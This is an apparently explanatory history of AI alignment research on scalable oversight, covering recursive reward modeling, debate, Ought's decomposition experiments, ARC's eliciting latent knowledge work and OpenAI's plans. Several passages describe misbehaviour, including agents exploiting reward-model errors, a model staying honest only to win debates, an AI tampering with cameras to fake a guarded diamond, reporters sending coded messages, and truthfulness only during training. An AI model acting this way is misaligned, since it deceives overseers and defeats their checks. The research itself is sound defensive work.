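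The person now depends on the assistants' reports. Someone teaching an assistant to summarise plots has to check whether its summaries are accurate, either by reading the novels or by giving the assistant helpers of its own. OpenAI's later experiment with book summaries used helpers, and errors built up from one level to the next.

The reports must also cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, the novelist may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues hoped AI could help here too, with one agent listing the aspects to check and another looking for omissions.

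Jan Leike and his coauthors assumed that judging an outcome is easier than producing it, and that a reward model can learn what users want accurately enough. They thought the greatest weakness of reward modeling might be that agents find and exploit the reward model's errors. In earlier Atari experiments, researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted score kept rising while its real score collapsed. Continued human feedback can correct such errors, but in recursive reward modeling every agent and assistant has a reward model that needs correcting.

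Leike and colleagues compared the argument that recursive reward modeling is safe to a proof by induction. If the first agent is aligned, and each aligned agent can help train another aligned one, then all of them are aligned. The second condition fails if an agent's small mistakes cause larger mistakes in the agent it helps train. Leike and colleagues left open whether training could prevent this.

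### How it differed from amplification

Christiano had suggested in 2014 that an agent could help its overseer decide what to approve, and his later schemes used each model to help train the next. Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modeling as a form of Christiano's iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation.

They thought recursive reward modeling differed from amplification mainly in what the person has to provide. Suppose someone wants to know how many pineapples there are in Denmark. In the version of amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested in 2018, the model learns from the way an expert breaks the question down into how many people live there, how many pineapples each of them eats in a year and how long a pineapple keeps. In recursive reward modeling, the agent can reach its estimate by any method, and the person judges the result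 with help from assistants, so the person has to break down the judging but not the work itself.

Leike and colleagues thought that imitating expert reasoning might produce systems that were easier to understand and trust, but that these systems might not be competitive on cost and performance. An agent that chooses its own methods can discover ones that no expert would have used, but it also has more ways to earn a good rating for bad work. The two approaches overlapped, since Christiano had also described versions of amplification that train on ratings. DeepMind's proposal mostly added a detailed programme of experiments that researchers could begin with existing methods.

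Debate and recursive reward modeling differ as follows:

| | Debate | Recursive reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A person who reads one exchange between two agents, or a model of that person | A person who examines the result with assistants' help, and a reward model trained on their judgments |
| What developers train | One model that argues both sides | A series of agents, each of which helps to judge the next |
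| Who looks for mistakes | An opponent that gains by finding them | Assistants rewarded for being helpful |
| What must hold | Refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and the debaters can find the flaws in each other's arguments | Judging is easier than producing, the assistants cover everything that matters, and errors don't build up |

Debate and recursive reward modeling can be combined. Leike and colleagues, who proposed recursive reward modeling, noted that the agents in their scheme could be copies of one model playing against each other.

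### Hubinger's objection

In May 2020 Hubinger, then at MIRI, compared 11 proposals for building advanced AI safely, including amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. For each, he asked whether a model that pursued its training objective would do what people want (outer alignment), and whether training would produce a model that pursued that objective (inner alignment). He also asked whether a leading developer could train the system this way without losing its lead, and whether the finished system would be good enough for the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

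He complained that most earlier work had focused on outer alignment. Even if honesty always won debates, training could produce a model that answers honestly only to win. Once training ends and nobody argues back, that model would have no reason to stay honest. Irving and colleagues had said that debate was not meant to make models reliable in new situations, which would require other methods.

Hubinger therefore added a safeguard to each proposal. He combined debate with transparency tools, which let people examine what happens inside a model. He combined recursive reward modeling with relaxed adversarial training, in which an overseer estimates how likely the model is to do something catastrophic and training lowers that estimate. But in his discussion of a different proposal, he doubted that transparency tools would expose a finished model that was trying to fool them. He thought the checks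 would probably have to be part of training to prevent deception from developing. Overseers would then need to understand a model's internal workings during training, a requirement Taylor had hoped in 2016 to avoid.

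## Ought's experiments with dividing up reasoning, 2018–2023

Amplification and recursive reward modeling both depend on the assumption that people can divide a hard problem, or the job of judging a solution, into easier parts. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, tested this assumption with human participants standing in for future AI systems. In a July progress update, Ought (2018) described its Factored Cognition project as an attempt to answer difficult questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces, each handled by someone who doesn't know the overall context.

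This last condition separates factored cognition from ordinary teamwork. Engineers who design a car also divide the work, but they all know they are designing a car. In HCH, a person answering a subquestion may see nothing else. The pieces have to be short because developers can collect many more examples of what a person does in ten minutes than of what a person does in ten years.

### Programming in relay

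In autumn 2018 Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment for Ought in which programmers solved puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before the next programmer took over. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need a short program. In one, the task is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A typical problem would have taken a programmer working alone 20 to 90 minutes.

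According to Ought (2018), 98 people signed up and took 281 turns at 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in total. They solved four, but 15 of the problems had fewer than five turns, which is less time than one person might have needed.

Some players spent their whole turn reading what others had written. Some players could not have solved the problems alone, so when an attempt failed, Ought could not tell whether dividing the work was the cause. Most needed several turns to learn to leave the next person in a good position instead of making as much progress as they could. In the longest chain, 41 players worked on one problem, and nobody fixed a mistake in one line of the code.

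### Trees of questions

Ought's other experiment that year used trees of questions and subquestions, as amplification does. In a web app called Mosaic, each participant saw one question and either answered it or wrote subquestions for others to answer. Ought held seven one-hour online sessions over two months, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece of work.

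A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few questions. Ought decided that the 90-second limit made people frantic and that it would be better to limit how much text each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. It also added "oracles", participants who knew the whole text and answered the subquestions that Ought expected to learn least from.

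Ought's tentative view was that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard, and that the sessions had probably not reached its hardest part. The participants were also unusual in that they knew the research background, as Stuhlmüller confirmed in an online comment. He said that Ought planned longer experiments with contractors.

Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, had more success with a formal task. He used a question-answering program to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. After he worked through two small expressions by hand, the program could evaluate all others by reusing his steps. A few human decisions can therefore be reused for an unlimited amount of computation. But the lambda calculus has a handful of fixed rules, and nobody knows of such rules for understanding prose.

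### Judging the experts

In March 2019 Ought switched from having people divide up tasks to having them divide up the evaluation of other people's answers. Ought (2019) explained that if an expert or a neural network can already produce a good answer, nobody needs to rebuild it from small pieces. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. An imperfect imitator cannot learn from a demonstration alone which of its mistakes matter, whereas judgments of which answers are better can serve as a reward.

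The new experiments worked as follows:

1. A judge has to decide what a music critic thought of an album, but can read at most 650 characters and so never sees the whole review.
2. Two experts have read the review. One gives an honest answer and the other a plausible wrong one.
3. The judge can ask the experts up to six questions. They can lie about anything except what the review says word for word and where it says it.
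4. For each question, a different judge decides which expert's reply is honest, using the same procedure. This continues until some judge decides without asking anything.

Each judge in these experiments sees only a fragment of the exchange, whereas in the original debate proposal one judge reads all of it. With six questions per judge, three levels of questioning can produce 258 subquestions (6 + 36 + 216). One tree of questions ran for more than two months without reaching an answer, although 22 people had completed 195 assignments on its 42 subquestions. Ought then had the two experts agree to explore a single branch and accept each other's answers elsewhere, which made the game more like an ordinary debate.

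Ought had hoped that participants would develop good strategies as they tried to win, but many of their strategies worked only for album reviews or under the rules of the game. Skilled participants also made careless mistakes, so Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and combining their votes. In October 2019 it wrote that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

### Evaluating arguments one step at a time

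Ought's next experiment used much smaller trees. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert. For each review, an expert wrote a claim that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim, whether true or false, with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step. Judges saw one step at a time, without the review, and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true.

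At least four judges rated every step. Ought used a chosen percentile of their ratings as the step's score, and accepted a claim only if every step scored above a chosen threshold. The more steps a sound argument has, the more likely this rule is to reject it. If judges correctly passed each sound step 80 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, an argument with four sound steps would pass only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴).

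Ought analysed 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It cared most about not accepting false claims, so it picked the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80 per cent of accepted claims true:

| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
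| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Ought chose these settings after seeing the data. The best settings for the full arguments rejected a claim if almost any judge rated any step below 23 per cent. With the median rating and a threshold of 75 per cent, accuracy was only 55 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim. The choice of settings mattered so much because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

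Only the comparison between the last two rows bears on factored cognition. A judge who sees a claim with its quotations is evaluating the whole argument, undivided. Dividing the argument raised accuracy by only four percentage points. Ought said its results did not show a significant difference, and some judges of divided arguments had also seen more text.

Lost context explains some of the errors. One expert defended the false claim that a film was about high-school activists by quoting the reviewer's references to "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults. Details scattered through the review made this clear, but the second expert could not fit them into a 200-character quotation.

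In another case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statements were spreading. The subclaims showed only that the film made political statements and that he was glad it was spreading despite a ban in China. Judges missed the gap. The second expert could see it but could not point it out because the rules allowed only quotations, so better rules might have helped. In the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described, by contrast, neither debater could find the flaw.

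The experts made mistakes too, although they were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. At one typical setting, judges rejected 12 true claims, and errors in the experts' written arguments contributed to eight of those rejections.

### Supervising process instead of outcomes

Ought then turned to software and built Elicit, which first helped people make forecasts and later helped them find and summarise academic papers. Ought had always planned to automate the work of its participants, and had used people because language models could not yet reason about open-ended questions. In Ought's 2019 tests, a system based on GPT-2 divided up trivia questions, searched Google for the parts and answered about 30 per cent correctly. On estimation questions, such as how many cells are in a tiny frog, the model's steps matched a person's only 15 per cent of the time. By 2023 Ought had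 tools for programs that called a language model thousands of times, far more than its participants could have managed.

Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explained the thinking behind this work in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay Ought (2022) published in April. The essay contrasts outcome-based systems, which learn from final results, with process-based systems, which follow steps that people can understand and supervise directly. Engineers' trust in a new space telescope is process-based, because it comes from understanding the telescope's parts and deployment plan rather than from watching similar telescopes succeed.

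An outcome-based business adviser, for example, would learn from the returns on its past decisions, while a process-based one would imitate decisions that a supervisor with AI tools judged good in advance. The process-based approach is close to Christiano's 2014 proposal to rate actions instead of outcomes.

Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons to supervise process rather than outcomes. For some questions, such as what effects a policy will have over several decades, the outcome is known too late to train on. Also, a system that never trains on a measure of outcomes has no incentive to learn to game it.

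Stuhlmüller and Byun also explained why process-based systems might lose out to outcome-based ones. A developer who starts with well-understood components can almost always improve a measured result by training them all together, but the components may then stop doing the jobs people gave them. Image recognition and language processing had already moved to this kind of joint training. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system might reject such changes to itself, but they thought the pressure to optimize for outcomes was stronger.

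Supervising process still depends on the supervisor. A wrong step can look right, and people cannot fully inspect how a neural network carries out each step. The post *Thoughts on process based supervision* also objects that the approach might leave a highly advanced AI unable to do anything significant. This objection is based on the expectation that such an AI will rely on a kind of reinforcement learning similar to learning in the human brain.

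### Iterated decomposition

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, described how Ought applied these ideas to Elicit. Their method resembles debugging:

1. Divide a task into a few steps that a language model can carry out.
2. Run the resulting program on examples with known answers.
3. Score its answers.
4. For each wrong answer, find the step that failed. Ought wrote a tool called ICE that displays every call to the model with its inputs and outputs.
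5. Improve that step, for instance by dividing it further or giving the model more context, and repeat from step 2.

They tested it on three tasks, using papers they had held back during development:

| Task | Answers scored | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Report how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
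| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

Elicit's existing program picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and had a language model answer from it. When asked simply whether a trial had used a placebo, it was wrong about 14 of 48 trials, all 14 of which had used one. In ten of them, the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo. The revised program asked the model about every paragraph and combined the answers, which raised accuracy on this question from 71 to 98 per cent.

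A crude program that searched for words such as "placebo" scored 94 per cent, though it described the placebo correctly only 10 per cent of the time. The researchers also wrote a chain of reasoning modelled on their own, which identified each group of patients and checked whether one had received a placebo, but it contributed almost nothing.

For the other two tasks, the program measured how readily the model would reply that a paragraph did not mention the answer. If that reply has t tokens (words or parts of words) and the model gives them probabilities p_1 to p_t, the paragraph's score is

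exp((log p_1 + … + log p_t) / t)

A low score means the paragraph probably contains the answer. On the treatment task, this method found 76 per cent of the relevant paragraphs, compared with 9 per cent for the old one. Accuracy rose from 53 to 61 per cent, and then to 70 when the researchers added examples of experts' answers to the prompt.

Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that their decompositions were fairly simple and mostly helped the model use a long text. That benefit may shrink as models get better at reading whole papers. The researchers could also tell which steps had failed because they always had the correct answers, which an overseer would not have for work beyond human ability. Reppert and colleagues hoped that language models would eventually design and debug decompositions whose steps people could still understand.

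### Whether the idea failed or moved into software

In September 2023, Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one (Ought, 2023). Ought sold it the intellectual property in return for a stake, and most of the staff moved to the new company. Ought's board expected the nonprofit to do little for the next few years. Elicit had raised $9 million and reported that more than 200,000 researchers used its product every month.

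A reader of Evans's LessWrong post about the 2020 study asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. It is reasonable to conclude that decomposition by people had failed as a research route. In two years of experiments, Ought never showed that a group of people who each saw a fragment of a problem could reliably solve or judge it, and the resources required grew quickly even on reading tests and album reviews. But the experiments are weak evidence that division cannot work, because they were small and poorly controlled and did not separate the effects of division from those of inexperience, bad rules and short sessions.

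The technique also moved into software, at Ought and elsewhere. EleutherAI, a research group, used decomposition to get GPT-3 to do arithmetic that it otherwise could not. Anthropic's *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* reports that language models gave a more faithful written account of how they reached their answers when they answered subquestions separately. OpenAI trained reward models to judge mathematical reasoning step by step.

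These projects made decomposition useful, but for an easier problem than the one Ought had set itself in 2018. A developer who checks a program against known answers can discard the decompositions that don't work. Cotra's version of amplification requires people to divide problems that nobody can yet solve, and to trust the result without an answer to check it against. The 2019 experiments came closest to testing this, because their judges could not read the reviews, but Ought could not get those experiments to work reliably.

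## ARC and eliciting latent knowledge, 2021–2026

Amplification and debate need an AI system to present its reasons in steps that people can follow. The problem of obfuscated arguments suggested that some knowledge may not be expressible in such steps. After founding the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, Christiano looked for a way to train a model to report what it knows, including facts that nobody could check.

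### From better overseers to honest models

While he was at OpenAI, Christiano had tried to define how well informed an overseer needs to be. He called an overseer "universal" if it is better informed than any computation slightly less powerful than itself. Let E be the expectations of an outside observer, E₁ those of the overseer, and E₂ the beliefs that someone could reasonably attribute to the computation. The overseer is better informed if, for any quantity X and any simple fact Φ about E₁ and E₂,

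E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

This means the observer trusts the overseer's estimate even after learning the AI system's. If the overseer expects a firm to earn £3 million and the AI system's behaviour implies £8 million, an observer who hears both figures still expects £3 million. Such an overseer would solve Taylor's problem of informed oversight, because the AI system would know nothing that the overseer didn't.

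This is hard to achieve with programs that a computer finds by search. For example, training might produce a program that makes good predictions by simulating, atom by atom, a room with two people in it. The simulation would contain information about what the people are doing, but only as positions of atoms. The overseer would have to work out which atoms make up a person.

Imitative generalization, which Barnes and Christiano took up after their work on debate, tries to give people the knowledge that a model would otherwise learn for itself. It searches for the change z to people's understanding, such as a set of notes, that would most improve their predictions:

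z* = argmax_z Σ log P_H(y_i | x_i, z)

Here x_i is a past case, y_i is its known outcome, and P_H is the probability that a person who accepted z would assign to that outcome. A model learns to predict what people would say, so nobody has to read every candidate z. For example, z* might be a page of rules for reading X-rays, which doctors could apply to new patients.

In 2021 Christiano returned to a simpler method that he had traditionally avoided. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagined training an AI system both to make money and to answer questions, using only questions that people can answer reliably. If the system buys a share because it expects a merger, it should say so when asked. Training might produce a system that answers honestly, or one that predicts what a person would say. Both would do well in training, but the second would give wrong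 answers wherever people would be wrong.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* defines the answer of an idealised person as

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

where q is the question, ω is what the person observes and O(s) is what they would observe if the world were in state s. The person works out how likely each state is, given ω, and answers accordingly. If two states look the same, the person's answer is the same for both, even if the AI system knows which is real.

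Christiano saw two reasons why training might favour predicting people. If the training answers contain mistakes, training rewards a system that copies them, and a system that already predicts people for its main task can reuse that ability. He tried to design a training method that avoided both problems, but didn't think he had succeeded. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, written after work with Christiano, identifies many more problems with his proposal and patches some of them.

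He still thought a solution would need something like amplification and imitative generalization. But he now expected that imitative generalization would sometimes need a neural network to translate the model's thinking into human language. Training that translator raised many of the same difficulties as the simple method, so better overseers would not remove the need for honest models.

### The diamond in the vault

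In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu illustrated the problem, which they called ELK, with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system's predictor takes a video of the vault and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system evaluates many plans this way and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

People can't follow the more complicated plans, so they judge them only by the video. The system may therefore choose a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Extra cameras would help only until the system could tamper with all of them. But to predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering.

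Christiano and colleagues considered adding a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on recordings in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

To see what the reporter might learn, they assumed that both the predictor and people reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which and probabilities describing how. A person's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space.

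A direct translator is a reporter that searches the predictor's points for the diamond and describes the result in the person's terms. A human simulator instead works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
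| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a picture of the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training recordings contain only cases like the first two, so both reporters get perfect scores. If the people labelling the recordings make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistakes.

### Builder and breaker

ARC looked for a solution by playing a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The builder must then either show that the situation makes no sense or propose a new method. To win, the breaker must show that the model understands the question and gives a plainly wrong answer even though it knows the answer is wrong.

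The breaker's situation must be possible but need not be likely. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that worked for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to find another. It also let them test many ideas in the time one experiment would take. But a method that fails this test might still work on the AI systems that people actually build.

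One of the builder's proposals was to have a person run the vault and try to fool observers. If the camera software had 100 weaknesses and the operator exploited number 9, an observer who thought only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 would see nothing wrong. The operator would know what happened and could label the recording correctly, so a reporter that imitated the observer would be penalized.

The breaker replied with a reporter that imitates a more thorough person, who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This human simulator would answer every training question as well as the direct translator. But the AI system might later corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows. The simulator would miss this tampering, which the direct translator would report.

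Another proposal used the fact that the predictor works out what happens in the vault before it works out the video. The builder would add a penalty to the reporter's training:

total loss = question-answering loss + λ × computation used

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the computation includes everything the predictor must do to produce the information that the reporter reads. Suppose the predictor works out the theft at step 4 and finishes the video at step 10. (These step numbers are invented.) The direct translator can answer after step 4, while the human simulator has to wait until step 10, so training should favour the direct translator.

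The breaker described a thief who first tampers with the camera, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect it. If the tampering happens at step 2, it is clear by then that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A bad reporter could stop there and answer "yes, the diamond is safe", using less computation than the honest one. If this shortcut ever helped during training, the reporter might learn it.

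### Why better overseers were not enough

Christiano and colleagues also considered using AI assistants to teach people what the predictor knows. They assumed for the sake of argument that amplification, debate or recursive reward modeling could produce assistants that did science and reported their findings honestly. With these assistants' help, a person could run the vault in more sophisticated ways and label more of the recordings correctly.

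ARC still found a counterexample. The predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors and need not produce ideas that anyone understands. Science advances through steps that people understand, so it might need far more computation to learn the same facts. ARC gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might take much less computation than training a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does.

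ARC wanted a solution that used only slightly more computation than training the predictor. With so little extra computation, the assistants might discover only part of the predictor's latent knowledge, and the system could use the rest to tamper with the camera. Unlimited computation would remove this objection, but it would give developers a strong incentive to skip the extra work.

Imitative generalization might find the missing knowledge more efficiently, because it also searches for whatever predicts best. But the best set of variables might not include "diamond" or "thief", so people could use it to predict the video without knowing what it implied about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues called the problem of matching these variables to human concepts ontology identification, and were unsure whether it made up 5 or 50 per cent of what remained of ELK.

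The concern that AI-assisted science would fall behind gradient descent is a weaker case against amplification than obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano had seen in debates between people. Nobody had measured how large that gap would be. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that many optimists about alignment expected honest answers to generalise by themselves, or expected debate and similar methods to work long enough for AI systems to help find something better.

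### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to take the builder's role by proposing ways to elicit latent knowledge. A proposal could win a prize if it survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and gave another 24 proposals $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

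One winning idea, from Sam Marks, was to penalise a reporter whose answers change abruptly when the world changes slightly. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and halving the time on each attempt after that. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives much the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe".

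ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would also change abruptly.

The most common winning approach rewarded the reporter for giving answers that helped another AI system with a task such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should contain useful information about that state, but the reporter could also use its answers as a code. For example, if people can't tell what is happening on the far side of the moon, the reporter can give any answers about it and use them to send the other system a message. ARC accepted that such codes might take too much computation in practice.

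None of the proposals solved ELK. The organisers found several new tricks and counterexamples, but most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered. The organisers were surprised by how many people had arrived at the same ideas independently. The winners included Barnes and Jacob Hilton, who later became ARC's vice-president of research.

### Heuristic arguments and mechanistic anomaly detection

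ARC then turned from training a reporter to explaining why a model behaves as it does. Full mathematical proofs about large neural networks are far out of reach, so ARC studied heuristic arguments, which estimate a result from the structure of a calculation and can change when someone notices something new.

For example, how many of the whole numbers from 1 to 120 are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7? Half of all numbers are odd, two-thirds are not divisible by 3, and so on. Treating these facts as independent gives

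120 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 ≈ 27.4

The true number is 27. Now suppose someone applies the same argument to the 60 odd numbers from 1 to 119 without noticing that they are all odd. They would expect about 13.7, but the true number is still 27. The explanation is that the factor of 1/2 should not be there when every number is odd. ARC is betting that surprising behaviour in neural networks also has explanations.

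Mechanistic anomaly detection would use such explanations to detect when a model behaves as usual but for a different reason. In the vault, the predictor normally predicts that the camera will show a diamond because there is one on the pedestal. If a new plan puts a picture in front of the lens, the predicted video looks the same, but the usual explanation no longer accounts for it. The detector could flag this without translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. It would still have to ignore harmless changes, such as a new light bulb. Anthropic later tried a different approach to ELK, training models to draw on their own knowledge without human labels.

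ARC wants heuristic arguments, which analyse the network itself, to estimate a model's behaviour at least as accurately as running the model with the same amount of computation. If a network gives a certain output half the time, 10,000 trials will usually measure that rate to within about one percentage point. Heuristic arguments would be most useful for rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing it.

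One researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that in 2025 the organisation was making theoretical progress faster than at any time since 2022. ARC reports fairly general methods that can compete with random sampling on several kinds of problem. It also set up a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its estimates for small neural networks with random, untrained weights. Success with these networks would not show that the method can explain a language model. ARC still had a reputation for unusually abstract work, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account.

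### Christiano's return

ARC also tested AI models for dangerous abilities until December 2023, when its testing team became a separate nonprofit, METR. In April 2024 Christiano became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 but kept working for the government one day a week. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September.

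In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano called ARC's approach the most promising single "backup plan" if more conventional methods failed. He guessed that existing methods had a 20 to 30 per cent chance of breaking down before AI became broadly superhuman. For example, people relying on AI advisers they can't trust might become unable to recognise malicious behaviour, even when an adviser points it out. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast described ARC's work as a "theoretical backup plan" when he introduced Christiano's lectures in November.

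ARC's plan is to explain why a model behaves well in training, use that explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and then train it to avoid any predicted problems. For instance, the explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

Christiano wrote that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that all computations have good explanations, which he thought very likely and which mathematicians and physicists tend to assume. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to behave that way, and he gave this less than even odds. One reader objected that alignment is not mainly a property of a model, so even a complete account of a model's computation might not show whether it is aligned.

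He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. In 2021 he had estimated a chance of perhaps 50 per cent that ELK was solvable in the worst case, but that estimate had no deadline. He thought ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the approach was going to fail, he saw a significant chance that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

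## OpenAI's AI-assisted evaluation and the Superalignment team, 2022–2024

While ARC looked for a method that would work even in the worst case, OpenAI wanted methods good enough to train an AI system that could take over the search. Jan Leike, who had led DeepMind's paper on recursive reward modeling, now ran OpenAI's alignment team.

### The plan of August 2022

Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out the strategy in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). It had three parts:

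1. Train AI systems with human feedback.
2. Train AI systems to help people evaluate other systems' work.
3. Train AI systems to do alignment research.

Training with human feedback took relatively few resources. InstructGPT needed about 20,000 hours of feedback and less than 2 per cent of the computing used in GPT-3's original training. But OpenAI expected models to produce work, such as large codebases and scientific papers, in which people could not find all the flaws. To help people evaluate such work, it relied mainly on recursive reward modeling. It already had a model that summarised books and another that browsed the web and supplied quotations so that people could check its answers.

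The third and most ambitious part was to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Leike, Schulman and Wu knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working indefinitely, and thought one would be very hard to find, so they proposed leaving later problems to this system. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing its work.

They expected such a system to be easier to align than one far beyond human ability, because it would need only human-level skill in the relevant subjects. Language models had also been trained on a great deal of text about human values, and did not pursue goals of their own "out of the box". This last point is now weaker, because developers have since trained language models to work towards goals for long periods.

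The plan depended on the claim that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. Leike supported this with examples from other fields, such as peer review in machine learning. Critics replied that people already find alignment research difficult to evaluate. Yudkowsky and Christiano, for example, had discussed amplification at length and still disagreed about whether it could work.

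Even fairly good reviewers may accept more unsound proposals than sound ones. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one in ten of an AI researcher's proposals is sound, and that reviewers accept 90 per cent of the sound ones and 20 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 proposals, they would accept 90 that are sound and 180 that are not. Two-thirds of the accepted proposals would be wrong, even if reviewing took a hundredth of the time that writing does. Experiments could expose some of the errors, but not those that appear only in systems more capable than any the reviewers can test.

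OpenAI itself listed several weaknesses in the plan, including that AI assistants might amplify subtle biases and that the least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use. Leike had acknowledged in March 2022 that such a system might speed up AI development more than alignment research, because the two involve much the same daily work. A forum post from late 2022, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, invited people to criticise the plan, and several published critiques.

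### Faults that a model detects but does not explain

OpenAI had published evidence for the second part of the plan two months earlier. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique was that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft.

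In the main experiment, labellers listed as many faults in a summary as they could. Those who also saw eight critiques by the model, which they could copy, edit or ignore, found about 50 per cent more faults. For summaries the model had written, labellers found faults in 54 per cent without the critiques and 78 per cent with them.

To check whether labellers were accepting bad suggestions, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw planted in each. Assisted labellers found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for unassisted labellers. The summaries' writers judged 71 per cent of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, and 73 per cent of the unassisted labellers', so assistance did not noticeably lower the quality of criticisms. Most of the extra faults that assisted labellers found were minor, and the task took at most ten minutes.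 The study therefore showed that critiques make people more thorough at work they can already judge.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can explain every fault that it detects. They trained the same model to say whether an answer had a flaw and to describe the flaw, then used each skill to choose the better of two answers:

- **Detection:** the model rates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the one with the lower rating.
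- **Explanation:** the model criticises each answer, a person judges how serious the valid criticisms are, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious ones.

If detection picks better answers, the model has information that its critiques leave out. Suppose the answers chosen by detection beat a random answer 62 per cent of the time, and those chosen by explanation 56 per cent. The gap is then six percentage points. (The figures are invented. A perfect judge choosing between two answers would score 75 per cent.)

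On summaries, models were better at detecting flaws than at explaining them, by about the same margin for small models as for large ones. They were also better at detection on a logic puzzle, but better at explanation on addition and a reading test. Larger models did not reliably explain more of what they detected. Some of what models detect but don't explain may be of little use to an overseer. A model might, for instance, recognise a careless writer's style without noticing any particular mistake. But ARC's work on latent knowledge would also predict a lasting gap, and Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that critiques don't help when a model cannot put a problem into words.

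### Checking each step

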